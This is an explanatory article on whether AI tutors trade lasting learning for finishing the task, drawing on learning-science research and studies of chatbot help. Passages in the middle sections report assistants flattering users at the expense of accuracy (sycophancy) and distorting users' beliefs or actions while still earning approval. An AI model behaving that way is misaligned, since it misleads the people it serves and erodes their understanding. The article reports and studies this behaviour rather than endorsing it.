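# AI tutors that favour finishing the task over lasting understanding

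## Performance, learning and what an AI tutor does

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student with a subject through conversation. The student types a question or an attempted answer, and the program replies with an explanation, a hint, a correction or another exercise. The designers of early tutors such as AutoTutor had to write every feedback rule by hand. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, removed most of that work. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that a developer can now make a fluent tutor from a single written instruction, and that products such as Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students. Other students use a general-purpose chatbot, which gives full answers when asked. Both kinds of program can usually help a student reach the right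 answer, but studies disagree on whether the student can later do so alone.

A student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9. When she puts 9 back into the original equation, she gets 15 on the left and 23 on the right. She can't see what went wrong, so she asks for help.

One helper writes out the whole solution, showing that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the left side is 3x − 12, and x = 17. Another leads her to the answer with small questions. What is 3 times x? What is 3 times 4? So what does the left side become? What is left if you take 2x from both sides? She answers each in a few seconds and arrives at 17. A third tells her to look again at what the 3 multiplies, and then waits.

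All of these exchanges can end with 17 on the page, and the page will look much the same in every case. Next week, though, she may have to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8 with nobody to ask. If she read the full solution closely, she may have spotted her slip at once and never make it again, but she may also have copied it out and moved on. The small questions had her doing arithmetic while the helper chose every step, and next week she will have to choose the steps herself. The lone hint left her to find her own mistake, which is good practice if she found it, but if she didn't, she may have given up with nothing.

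Psychologists describe this gap as the difference between performance and learning. Performance is how well a student does on a task now, with whatever help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what the student can do without help. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Acquiring an Accurate Mental Model of Human Learning*, point out that an observer can see performance but has to infer learning from retention and transfer. Retention is keeping a skill over weeks, months or years. Transfer is using it on problems that differ from the ones practised. A student who solves 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8 next week would show retention. To show transfer, she might work out the full price of a ticket when five tickets at 2 euros off each cost as much as three full-price tickets and an 8-euro programme. This problem uses the same equation, but she would have to set it up herself.

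Researchers describe transfer as ranging from near to far, depending on how much the new situation resembles the old one. Transfer often fails. *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* describes the "inert knowledge" problem, in which people have the knowledge they need but can't apply it in a new situation.

### Why a good practice session can mislead

In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that performance during practice is often an unreliable guide to learning, which can be greater or smaller than performance suggests.

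Learning can happen without any improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food, and made as many errors as rats that never got food. On day 11 the experimenters put food at the end. The group's errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, so they had been learning the maze during the ten days without food.

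The reverse case, in which students do well in practice but retain less, matters more for tutoring. In a 2007 experiment, students learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. Some did four problems on one shape before going on to the next, while others got the shapes in mixed order. The students who worked shape by shape solved more problems during practice, but those who practised in mixed order did better on a test a week later. This may be because students on their fourth problem with the same shape already know the method and only have to do the arithmetic, whereas students with a mixed set have to work out which method applies each time.

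Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed a more general explanation in 1992. They distinguished retrieval strength, which is how easily something comes to mind now, from storage strength, which is how firmly it is connected to everything else a person knows. Current performance reflects only retrieval strength. In their theory, the more easily something already comes to mind, the less studying it adds to storage strength, so practice that feels effortless may produce little lasting learning. This is the reasoning behind "desirable difficulties", obstacles that slow a learner down in practice and improve later recall.

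The experiments in the review mostly varied the timing, order and conditions of practice, often with word lists or physical movements. Their results make it hard to treat a successful practice session as evidence of learning. However, the experiments predate chatbots and don't establish that a chatbot's help harms learning.

Asking students how much they learned doesn't help much. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates said that studying in one block was more effective than spacing it out, despite a century of evidence to the contrary. In another experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles and did better on a test when the painters' works had been mixed together. Even after taking the test, most of them said that seeing one painter at a time had helped more. A student who rates a tutoring session highly may be reporting how smoothly it went rather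 than how much they learned.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that research on AI in education often blurs the two. Their example is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies. It was meant to examine "student learning" but reported effects on "academic performance". They want researchers to use retention and transfer tests instead.

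An unaided test is one that students take without access to AI. If they take it straight after practice, the material is still fresh. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which covers training in physiotherapy and medicine, explains that the usual remedy is a rest of some hours or days so that temporary effects can fade. Here, a delayed test means an unaided test that students take days or more after practice.

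### Handing the work to a tool

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as using a shopping list instead of memory or a calculator instead of mental arithmetic. This is mostly harmless, because a shopper doesn't need to memorise the list. It becomes a problem for a student when the tool does the work the exercise was meant to practise. The algebra student loses very little by using a calculator for 3 × 4, but if a chatbot expands the bracket for her, she misses practice on the one step she got wrong.

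*Outsourcing cognition* similarly distinguishes assistive offloading, which supports a person's thinking, from substitutive offloading, which replaces it. The same tool can do either. Offloading also frees mental capacity, and a learner might use that capacity for the harder part of the problem or just think less.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested these possibilities with a copying task. People rebuilt arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet, and could see either the original or their own copy but never both at once. When a two-second delay made looking back more tiresome, they looked less often and relied more on memory. They did worse at copying but later remembered the arrangements better. In a further experiment, some people had to look back as much as possible. Those who knew that a memory test was coming made up for nearly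 all of the resulting memory loss. Remembering pictures is very different from understanding algebra, but the result suggests that the harm from offloading depends partly on whether the person is trying to learn.

### From text predictor to assistant to tutor

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts a large language model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. The model learns a great deal of algebra this way, but it does not develop a consistent habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how such a model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to a governor, a senator and fragments of web pages, whereas a model that has had further training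 answers in two sentences and stops.

Developers call that further training post-training. They first train the model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns the question-and-answer format. Next, people compare several replies to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given reply. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Lambert describes a newer stage in which the model practises on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and earns a reward for getting them right.

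Company documents describe the same kinds of human input. OpenAI has people write sample answers and rate the model's own, and uses both in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid workers. In the standard method, people rate individual replies. A person rating the algebra exchange judges what is on the screen and cannot know how the student did a week later. This is one suspected cause of over-helping, the habit of giving more help than serves the student's learning, even when the student asked for it.

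The easiest way to turn an assistant into a tutor is with a prompt. The developer adds instructions before the conversation, such as "ask a guiding question before showing any solution." This takes minutes and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps whatever habits it learned in post-training.

A developer can also train the model further, either on transcripts of good tutoring or by rewarding replies that teach well. This changes the model itself, but it requires a measure of good teaching that a computer can apply thousands of times.

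The developer can also build ordinary software around the model. This software might keep a running estimate of which skills the student has mastered, choose the next exercise, or decide to give a hint and leave the wording to the model. Many products combine these methods. Of the 88 papers that Adak and colleagues examined, 15 described a model trained specifically for tutoring and 20 described a system that kept an explicit estimate of what the student knew.

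An answer-withholding tutor is an AI tutor instructed or trained to give hints and questions before, or instead of, the solution. The term covers two of the helpers from the algebra example, the one that asks a string of small questions and the one that gives a single hint. A tutor can withhold the final answer and still do nearly all of the thinking for the student.

### How a trial measures an effect

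Suppose a school finds that pupils who use a chatbot for homework get lower exam marks. The chatbot may have held them back, or pupils who were already struggling may have used it more. A randomised trial avoids this ambiguity by assigning pupils at random either to receive the tutor or to join a control group without it, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials of this type. In the first, they recruited 354 people online and randomly split them into two groups. One group did twelve fraction problems with a chatbot in a sidebar, and the control group did the same twelve without help. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone.

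What the control group does matters a great deal, because a tutor can more easily improve on no help at all than on a textbook with worked solutions, a human teacher or an ordinary chatbot.

In an invented example, 200 pupils, half in a tutor group and half in a control group, sit a delayed test out of 100. The control group averages 60 and the tutor group 63. Whether three points is a lot depends on how widely pupils' scores vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. When scores follow the usual bell shape, about two thirds of them fall within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 15 points, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD, which would move a pupil from the middle of the control group up about eight places in a hundred.

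Two groups of pupils will rarely have identical average scores even if the tutor has no effect, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around the estimated effect. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the invented trial, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48 SD. It includes zero, so the tutor may have had no effect, but it also includes effects that a school would be very pleased with. With 800 pupils and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between 0.06 and 0.34 SD. This excludes zero, so a tutor with no effect would be unlikely to produce such a result.

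Researchers can use the SD to compare results on a ten-question quiz with results on a national exam, which is useful but can mislead. An effect of 0.2 SD on an exam taken months after practice is far more impressive than the same effect on a quiz taken ten minutes after.

### What the evidence has to answer

Three questions about AI tutors need answers. The first is whether an assistant trained to be helpful gives students too much help. The second is whether step-by-step guidance from a tutor that withholds answers produces lasting learning or only makes the session look more like teaching. The third is whether the evaluations behind claims about AI tutors measured learning at all.

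Adak and colleagues rank evidence about AI tutors on a five-rung ladder. The lowest rung is checks on single replies or parts of a system. The second is judgements of whether the tutoring looks like good teaching, and the third is measures of what happens in the task or conversation, such as whether the student finishes the problem. The fourth is measured learning gains in real students, and the fifth is transfer or delayed retention. The ladder ranks how strong a claim about learners a study can support, not how well researchers ran it. A careful study of tutors' replies can't show what students learned, even though it may be better research than a sloppy trial with students.

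## Why an assistant trained to be helpful may help too much

The usual explanation for over-helping is that developers train assistants on a short-sighted objective, a goal that scores each reply or session by its immediate result and ignores what the student can do later. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers reward replies that people rate highly at once.
2. People rate a full answer highly.
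3. The cost to learning appears later, and nobody feeds it back into training.
4. So training pushes the assistant towards full answers, even when a student would learn more from less help.

Nobody has to intend this, because a rater sees only the reply and not how the student gets on a week later.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, covering companionship, emotional support and work as well as learning. Their paper draws together other people's studies and reports no new experiment. They say that training is only one cause of the harms they describe.

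### What developers reward

It is mostly true that developers reward immediate approval, but this omits much of current training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, alongside artificial examples that developers generate from written descriptions of how a model should behave. These descriptions can mention a user's long-term interests, but according to Denton and colleagues, developers who train on written principles still generally apply them to isolated replies rather than to long conversations or months of use.

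Training a model on problems with checkable answers doesn't depend on ratings, but it is also short-sighted because it rewards only the final answer. It may strengthen a habit of finishing whatever problem the model is given. This is a guess, because the model isn't talking to a student when it practises alone.

Companies also have commercial reasons to favour quick answers. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward fast, easy interactions that keep users satisfied.

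Measuring results over a longer period wouldn't necessarily help. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for users. Early versions maximised clicks and likes. Platforms then realised that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests and switched to longer-term measures, but mostly retention and continued engagement. Retention would be a poor measure for a tutor, because a student who has learned the material may stop using the chatbot, while one who can't do her homework without it comes back every evening.

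### Whether people prefer full answers

It is less clear that people rate full answers above hints. Of the 330 students surveyed in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% wanted a tutor to give the correct answer directly, and more than half wrote that an AI tutor should never do so. Learners in a small design study, *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), also preferred small hints and several attempts to an immediate solution. If students rated replies according to these preferences, training on their ratings would produce an assistant that gives hints.

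However, people may behave differently once they have a problem in front of them. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants with a chatbot said they used it mainly to get direct answers. They received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to care about learning fractions. Students might use the chatbot differently when they have an exam coming up, but perhaps not when their homework is due in an hour.

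People who have used a questioning tutor have mixed opinions of it. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, randomly assigned students on a graduate robotics course to one of two tutors. One asked reflective questions, and the other made students improve their request before it would answer. By the third lab session, students with the questioning tutor improved more between the tests given before and after the session, but they considered their tutor less efficient. They had started that session with lower scores, though, so they had more room to improve.

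In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who talked through each mistake with a questioning tutor spent more time on practice, yet reported more interest and less frustration than people who only read explanations. Participants also rated explanations as more effective than seeing only the correct answer, but the explanations didn't reliably teach them more, which is another reason to distrust ratings. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that tasks feel shorter with AI help because they take less effort. This could also bias immediate ratings towards full answers.

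Unlike students, the paid workers who compare replies for a developer have no homework to finish and no exam to sit. They may prefer a full answer because it looks more complete, or a good hint because it looks like good teaching. None of these studies tested this directly by having the workers choose between a full solution and a well-made hint for the same student.

The largest set of ratings concerns a different type of harm. Sharma and colleagues searched more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude, all rated thumbs up or thumbs down by users, for ones in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by scripting messages to a romantic partner. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers don't count losing a skill as harmful in itself, so the finding supports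 the argument about tutoring only by analogy.

They also found that training may not directly reflect this approval. They took 360 artificial conversations designed to provoke the risky replies, generated many replies to each, and picked the ones that a standard reward model scored highest. This did not change the rate of risky replies much, so the reward model neither strongly favoured them, as users apparently did, nor filtered them out.

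General-purpose assistants give very direct help. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on an American university course in AI. The students used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, whose only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." It gave a complete solution in 55.2% of replies, and in another 40.3% it explained an approach that the student still had to apply. Hints and invitations to try first together made up 2.3%. The classifier, itself a language model, mislabelled solutions as explanations more often than the reverse, so the true share of complete solutions may be higher. The replies gave the most help when students had asked the model to write something, so some of this directness comes from following the students' requests.

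### A cost that arrives too late

Developers have practical reasons for leaving later harms out of training. Denton and colleagues explain that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are hard to run at scale, and that their results usually arrive after the model is built. Outcomes are also hard to trace to a particular reply. If the algebra student fails her test, the reason could be the chatbot, her teacher or a bad night's sleep. Even if it was the chatbot, a developer would have to work out which of its replies over the term were responsible.

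In Sharma and colleagues' data, users' ratings depended heavily on whether the harm was visible by the time they rated the interaction. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. Interactions with signs of such regret had a much lower share of thumbs up than average. Where users had taken on false beliefs without noticing, the share stayed above average. A student who has copied out a solution and feels she understands it is closer to the second group, because nothing in the session shows her otherwise.

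The argument also depends on full answers doing some harm. Liu and colleagues found harm after about ten minutes of chatbot use, but other evidence is less clear. In Lee and colleagues' data, the average level of help a student had received barely predicted later exam scores once the researchers accounted for earlier marks and the kinds of message the student sent. It explained an extra one to two percentage points of the variation, which could easily be chance. But nearly all replies gave a lot of help, so we can't tell from the data how students would have done with much less.

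*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) discusses a workplace study in which workers seem to have learned from an AI assistant. When the assistant went down, they still did better than they had before they ever used it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely did best. The paper attributes this to customers' immediate responses to each suggestion, which let workers see what worked. A student who copies an algebra solution gets no such response until the test.

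### The comparison with sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often explain it as they do over-helping: people like replies that agree with them, and training on their ratings strengthens the assistant's tendency to agree. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in blind comparisons, people consistently preferred models trained on human preferences. But this training also amplified traits, such as sycophancy, that suit a short evaluation better than months of use.

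A careful rater can catch sycophancy more easily than over-helping. If the algebra student insists that x = 9 is right and the assistant agrees, a rater who checks the algebra will mark the reply down. A full solution ending in x = 17 is correct, clear and polite, so the same rater would find nothing wrong with it. The problem, if there is one, lies in what the student does afterwards. More expert raters and better fact-checking should therefore reduce sycophancy more than over-helping.

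Correcting over-helping is also more likely to annoy people than correcting false reassurance. Few users who ask whether their answer is right want to hear a falsehood, but a student who asks for the solution does want it, and an assistant that withholds it overrides a clear request.

### Missing information and the student's own wishes

An assistant may also help too much because it doesn't know why someone is asking, as well as because its objective is short-sighted. Even if a developer managed to train an assistant entirely on how well people do months later, it would often lack this information. The message "solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5" might come from a pupil practising for a test, a parent checking homework or an engineer who needs a number. A hint may be best for the pupil, while the parent and the engineer just need the answer, 17.

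Most applications built on language models also start afresh each time, with no record of what the learner has struggled with or mastered, according to Hardman's *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Khosravi and colleagues. Developers can fix part of this without changing the training objective, by asking users whether they are studying or by keeping a record between sessions.

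A student may also ask for the answer even when she knows a hint would be better for her. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models this temptation. A junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate payoff and a long one with a larger, later payoff, and can do either with or without AI. Only working without AI can build skill. Passing up an immediate payoff takes self-control, which has a cost of α × (gap)², where the gap is the difference between the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff of the option she chooses, and α measures how hard she finds it to resist.

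Suppose the short project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and she succeeds 40% of the time alone and 90% of the time with AI. The long project is worth nothing now. Choosing it takes α × 0.4² = 0.16α in self-control if AI doesn't exist, and α × 0.9² = 0.81α if it does. Just having AI available makes the long project about five times as hard to stick to, even if she never uses it. In this model, the extra option can't harm someone with no self-control problem, because she can ignore it.

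Fudenberg and Levine also find cases in which AI leads the researcher to build skill she otherwise wouldn't have. But their model treats all AI as the same, so it can't compare a chatbot that gives answers with a tutor that gives hints.

Lee and colleagues' data fit all of these explanations. The model had gone through ordinary post-training, its instructions said nothing about teaching, and many of the students asked for solutions. To find out which cause matters most, researchers would need to run an experiment that changed one at a time.

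### A worked example

An invented example shows the trade-off. A student can solve 40% of one type of problem alone, and she practises on ten of them. If a chatbot gives her full answers, she completes all ten, and the share she can solve alone rises by 1 percentage point per problem, to 50%. If a tutor gives her hints, she solves only seven, but that share rises by 5 points for each of the ten she tries, to 90%.

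Let W be the number of similar problems the student must later attempt alone. With full answers, she can expect to solve 10 + 0.5W problems in total, and with hints 7 + 0.9W. Hints give the higher total when W is more than 7.5. A short-sighted objective counts only the ten practice problems, which means setting W to zero, so it favours full answers by ten to seven.

Some students won't cooperate with a tutor that withholds answers. Suppose half of all students ignore it and work alone, gaining 2 points per problem. They solve 4.9 of the ten problems on average and finish with a skill of 60%. The average across all students is then 5.95 solved problems and a final skill of 75%, and W has to exceed 16.2 for this tutor to beat one that gives full answers.

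| | Solved in practice | Final skill | Total solved if W = 0 | Total solved if W = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 10 | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| Hints | 7 | 90% | 7 | 25 |
| Hints, but half the students ignore the tutor | 5.95 | 75% | 5.95 | 20.95 |

If the students who ignored the tutor went to another chatbot for full answers, the threshold would return to 7.5. Those students would be no better or worse off than if the tutor had given them full answers, but the tutor's average benefit would halve.

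The result depends heavily on how much more a student learns from a hint than from a full answer. If hints added only 2 points each, W would have to exceed 30. If she read each full solution closely enough to gain 5 points from it too, hints would never match full answers. The example also ignores forgetting. It counts a problem solved with help today as equal to one solved alone later, which favours full answers, because nobody needs the solution to a practice problem for its own sake.

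Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, study a similar trade-off at work, where the output itself matters. A manager decides how much a worker should use AI. The worker's skill grows through unaided practice and fades with AI use, so someone who uses AI half the time settles at half their potential skill.

In the simplest version of the model, AI boosts everyone's output by the same amount regardless of skill, and a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit per period alone. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a manager who discounts future output at a rate of 0.1, the manager adopts any tool whose boost is above 0.75 units. But unless the boost is above 1.25, the worker's long-run prospects end up worse than they would have been without AI. If the manager is more impatient and discounts at 0.3, these thresholds become 0.5 and 1.5, which doubles the range of boosts at which managers adopt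 a tool despite the long-run loss. Even a patient, fully informed manager in this model will accept some loss of skill, because the gains come before the loss.

### Models of when to hold back

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) try to calculate when an assistant should stay quiet. They simulate a user who makes a series of decisions, some in familiar situations and some in unfamiliar ones. Without advice, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always correct, but the user doesn't always follow it. The probability of following it, which they call engagement, falls by 30% each time the advice turns out to have been unnecessary. It rises when the advice prevents a mistake, or when the user gets something wrong without advice.

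A user who at first follows all advice will, after five unnecessary pieces in a row, follow the next one only about 17% of the time. The AI can't observe the user's engagement directly, so it estimates it from the situation and from whether the user's decisions are correct. It then looks several steps ahead to decide whether to give advice.

In a simulation of 100 decisions, the user got 91% right when the AI stayed quiet in familiar situations, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. Staying quiet kept the user listening for when the advice mattered. The advantage disappeared when the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because it was then best to advise constantly.

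Steyvers and Mayer's model doesn't show that tutors should withhold answers, because the user in it never learns anything. The user's success rates without help stay fixed, and the only harm from excessive help is that the user stops paying attention. Their assistant helps whenever the user is likely to fail, whereas a tutor might hold back on some of those problems because the student could learn from them. They haven't yet tested the model's assumptions on people.

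*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives another reason, unrelated to learning, to withhold advice. If a person and an AI rely partly on the same evidence, the person may count that evidence twice, and a weak AI can then make the person's decisions worse.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) come closer to the tutoring problem in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, because they include how well people later perform without help in the reward. Their participants had to choose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as an overweight cook who wants to be more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation only on request.

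The reward was (1 − λ)p + λd, where p is 1 if the participant gets the current question right, and d is 1 if they later get a test question on the same concept right without AI. Setting λ to 0 rewards only the current answer, and raising it gives more weight to learning. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received randomly chosen types of help. They then used reinforcement learning, which searches for the choices that earn the most reward, to work out which help to give to whom.

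Buçinca and colleagues tried the resulting systems on 316 new people and then on another 964. Training for immediate accuracy reliably improved it. The system trained for learning produced significantly more learning than the accuracy system only in the first experiment, and only among people who scored low on a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers suggest that the learning signal was weak. In the training data, each concept came with four practice questions per block but only one unaided test question afterwards, so there was far less information about learning than about accuracy. They also suggest that none of the types of help reliably taught people much, which would limit what a system could achieve even with a better objective.

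### Adding other signals

These experiments show that developers don't have to rely on immediate ratings. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to choose each student's practice problems, instead of giving them in a fixed order, raised scores on a written exam taken without AI by 0.15 SD. Because the system changed the choice of problems, the result doesn't show how much help to give with each one. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes estimating from users' messages whether they are losing skills, and using that estimate as a reward. Other researchers have designed rewards specifically for tutors.

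Developers can also apply existing research without measuring each student's results. For example, they can use training or a prompt to tell the assistant to offer a hint first when someone is practising. It is therefore too strong to say that nobody takes the long-term harm into account. That is true only when a developer relies on immediate ratings alone. A rule like this still requires the assistant to recognise who is practising, and its value depends on how good the evidence is that hints work better.

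### When an answer is enough

Sometimes an answer is all a person needs, and then giving it isn't over-helping. In the worked example's terms, W is close to zero for the engineer with a single equation to solve. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone any less empowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation.

Students also make requests like this, such as checking a definition or the syntax of a command. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) examined programming students' conversations and found that they were least likely to continue productively after a direct answer. But it cautions that a direct answer may sometimes just have settled a simple request. The data don't distinguish a student who got what she needed and went back to work from one who gave up thinking.

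Withholding answers can also fail to help students learn. Hardman recounts that Khan Academy first designed Khanmigo to keep asking questions and never give the answer. Staff who read the transcripts found that some students who really didn't know the answer got frustrated and left. Khanmigo now asks for an attempt, gives a hint if the student is stuck, and shows a worked example after a genuine try.

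## What research before chatbots found about giving help

Long before chatbots, education researchers argued over whether students learn by struggling to produce answers themselves or whether beginners learn faster when someone shows them what to do. Good experiments support both positions. Khanmigo's present routine of an attempt, then a hint, then a worked example is a compromise between the two.

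### The case for effort

Retrieval practice means recalling material from memory instead of reading it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling, but those tested after a week recalled 42% of the reread passage and 56% of the other.

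In a second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on a single passage, with different mixtures of reading and recall. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they expected to remember it in a week.

| | Times read | Expected memory | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
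| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and did best after five minutes, but they did worst a week later. Testing only after five minutes would have made rereading look like the best way to study.

These experiments give a reason to worry about full solutions from chatbots, because a full solution gives a student something to reread. But the students in the experiments could already recall about 70% of a passage after studying it for five to seven minutes, whereas a student who has never learned to expand a bracket has no method to recall.

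Retrieval practice is one of the desirable difficulties. Matuschak's *Desirable difficulties, after Bjork* lists others that Robert Bjork described in 1994, including varying the details of a task and giving feedback less often. All of them lower performance during practice. In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction*, Bjork and Bjork (2023) warn that using them can go against common teaching practice and learners' intuitions.

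Bjork (2016) says in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that making learners produce an answer helps only if they have the knowledge and cues to succeed.

Productive failure, a method developed by Manu Kapur, seems to break this condition. Students attempt a problem they can't yet solve, and the teaching comes afterwards. *Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who hadn't yet learned about the standard deviation. Some spent two lessons in groups of three, trying to work out which of three footballers had scored most consistently over twenty years, with no help with the mathematics. The groups came up with about six methods each, but no group found the standard deviation. In the third lesson the teacher compared their methods and taught the correct one, and in the fourth they practised it. Other classes had the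 same teacher and the same number of lessons, but learned the formula first.

On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first were no worse at calculating a standard deviation, and were better at explaining why the formula works and at solving problems on a related topic that nobody had taught them. Each class used only one method, so differences between the classes may explain some of this, but Kapur reports that randomised experiments have since found the same advantage. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate benefit from attempting problems before being taught.

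The failure in these lessons was quite controlled. Kapur's team tested the problems beforehand to make sure students could make some progress with averages, graphs and common sense, and teaching always followed. Kapur accepts that students who solve problems with very little structure rarely learn much, so this research doesn't support a tutor that only asks questions and never explains anything.

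A tutor that gives hints throughout may not help students learn more than they would by struggling alone. In another of Kapur's studies, one seventh-grade class got hints and prompts while it struggled, and it did worse on the final test than a class that struggled alone. This evidence is weak because only one class used each method. But Kapur also cites an experiment by Loibl and Rummel in which prompts helped students produce better solutions during the struggle without improving what they learned.

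### The case for showing how

A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out. A beginner solving an equation uses much of her attention looking for something to try, which leaves little for noticing why a step works. A worked example removes that search. According to *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, many studies have found that worked examples help students learn, especially those who know little about the subject.

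So if the algebra student is new to brackets, the full solution might be the most useful reply she could get. But Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, draw on earlier research to argue that students learn from full solutions only if they explain the reason for each step to themselves. Teachers often follow an example with a similar problem for the student to solve, as the teacher did in Kapur's comparison classes.

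Demonstration without this kind of follow-up can work poorly. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe Wood and Middleton's 1975 study of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to make the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

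The benefit of worked examples also tends to shrink as students improve, and it can turn into a disadvantage. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and others named this the expertise reversal effect. A student who can already expand brackets learns little from reading how to do it, and the reading takes up time and attention she could have spent solving a problem.

This reversal doesn't always appear. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared several kinds of material that gave different amounts of help. It found no sign that students with more prior knowledge benefited from different kinds than students with less, although the researchers had expected a difference.

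Productive failure and worked examples do best on different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to as advice for beginners. Tech & Learning's *Study*, a magazine article about Sinha and Kapur's work, notes that teaching first was just as effective for procedural skills, such as carrying out a calculation, and that second- and fifth-graders didn't get the same advantage from struggling first as older students did. A twelve-year-old who needs to expand brackets reliably by Thursday is probably better off with an example, while an older student who needs to understand why a formula has the form it does may learn more by trying the problem first.

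### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven worked on Cognitive Tutors, a family of computer tutors best known for school mathematics. In 2007 they gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of how much to tell a student and how much to leave to her, given that both too much and too little help reduce learning. A student given too little help guesses, wastes time or gives up, while one given too much finishes the problem without practising the part she couldn't do.

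Even deciding when to point out a mistake involves this trade-off. Immediate feedback saved time even for strong university students using an early programming tutor. But when a tutor points out a mistake at once, the student never sees where it would have led. The algebra student learned something useful when she checked x = 9 and found that the two sides didn't match. She would have missed that if a tutor had stopped her at the first line.

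*Assistance dilemma*, from LearnLab, a research centre on the science of learning, calls the question of how much help to give a central battleground of the "education wars". It argues that neither side will turn out to be right, and that researchers have to work out the best amount of help for a particular goal and state of knowledge. A medium amount for one student is far too much for another, and the right amount changes as a student learns, so "give a medium amount" isn't much of a rule. A tutor that follows this advice needs a decent estimate of what the student already knows and has to keep it up to date.

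### Tutoring by the step

Studies of earlier computer tutors provide the most direct evidence on step-by-step help. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) presents the results of a 2011 review that sorted tutoring by how closely the tutor follows the student's work.

In answer-based tutoring, the student works on paper and types in a final answer, and the program gives feedback and perhaps a hint. In step-based tutoring, the student enters each line of working and the program checks it. Andes, a step-based physics tutor, turns correct steps green and wrong ones red, and has buttons for asking what is wrong or what to do next. In substep-based tutoring, the program also discusses the reasoning behind a single step. The review compared each kind, and human tutoring, with no tutoring.

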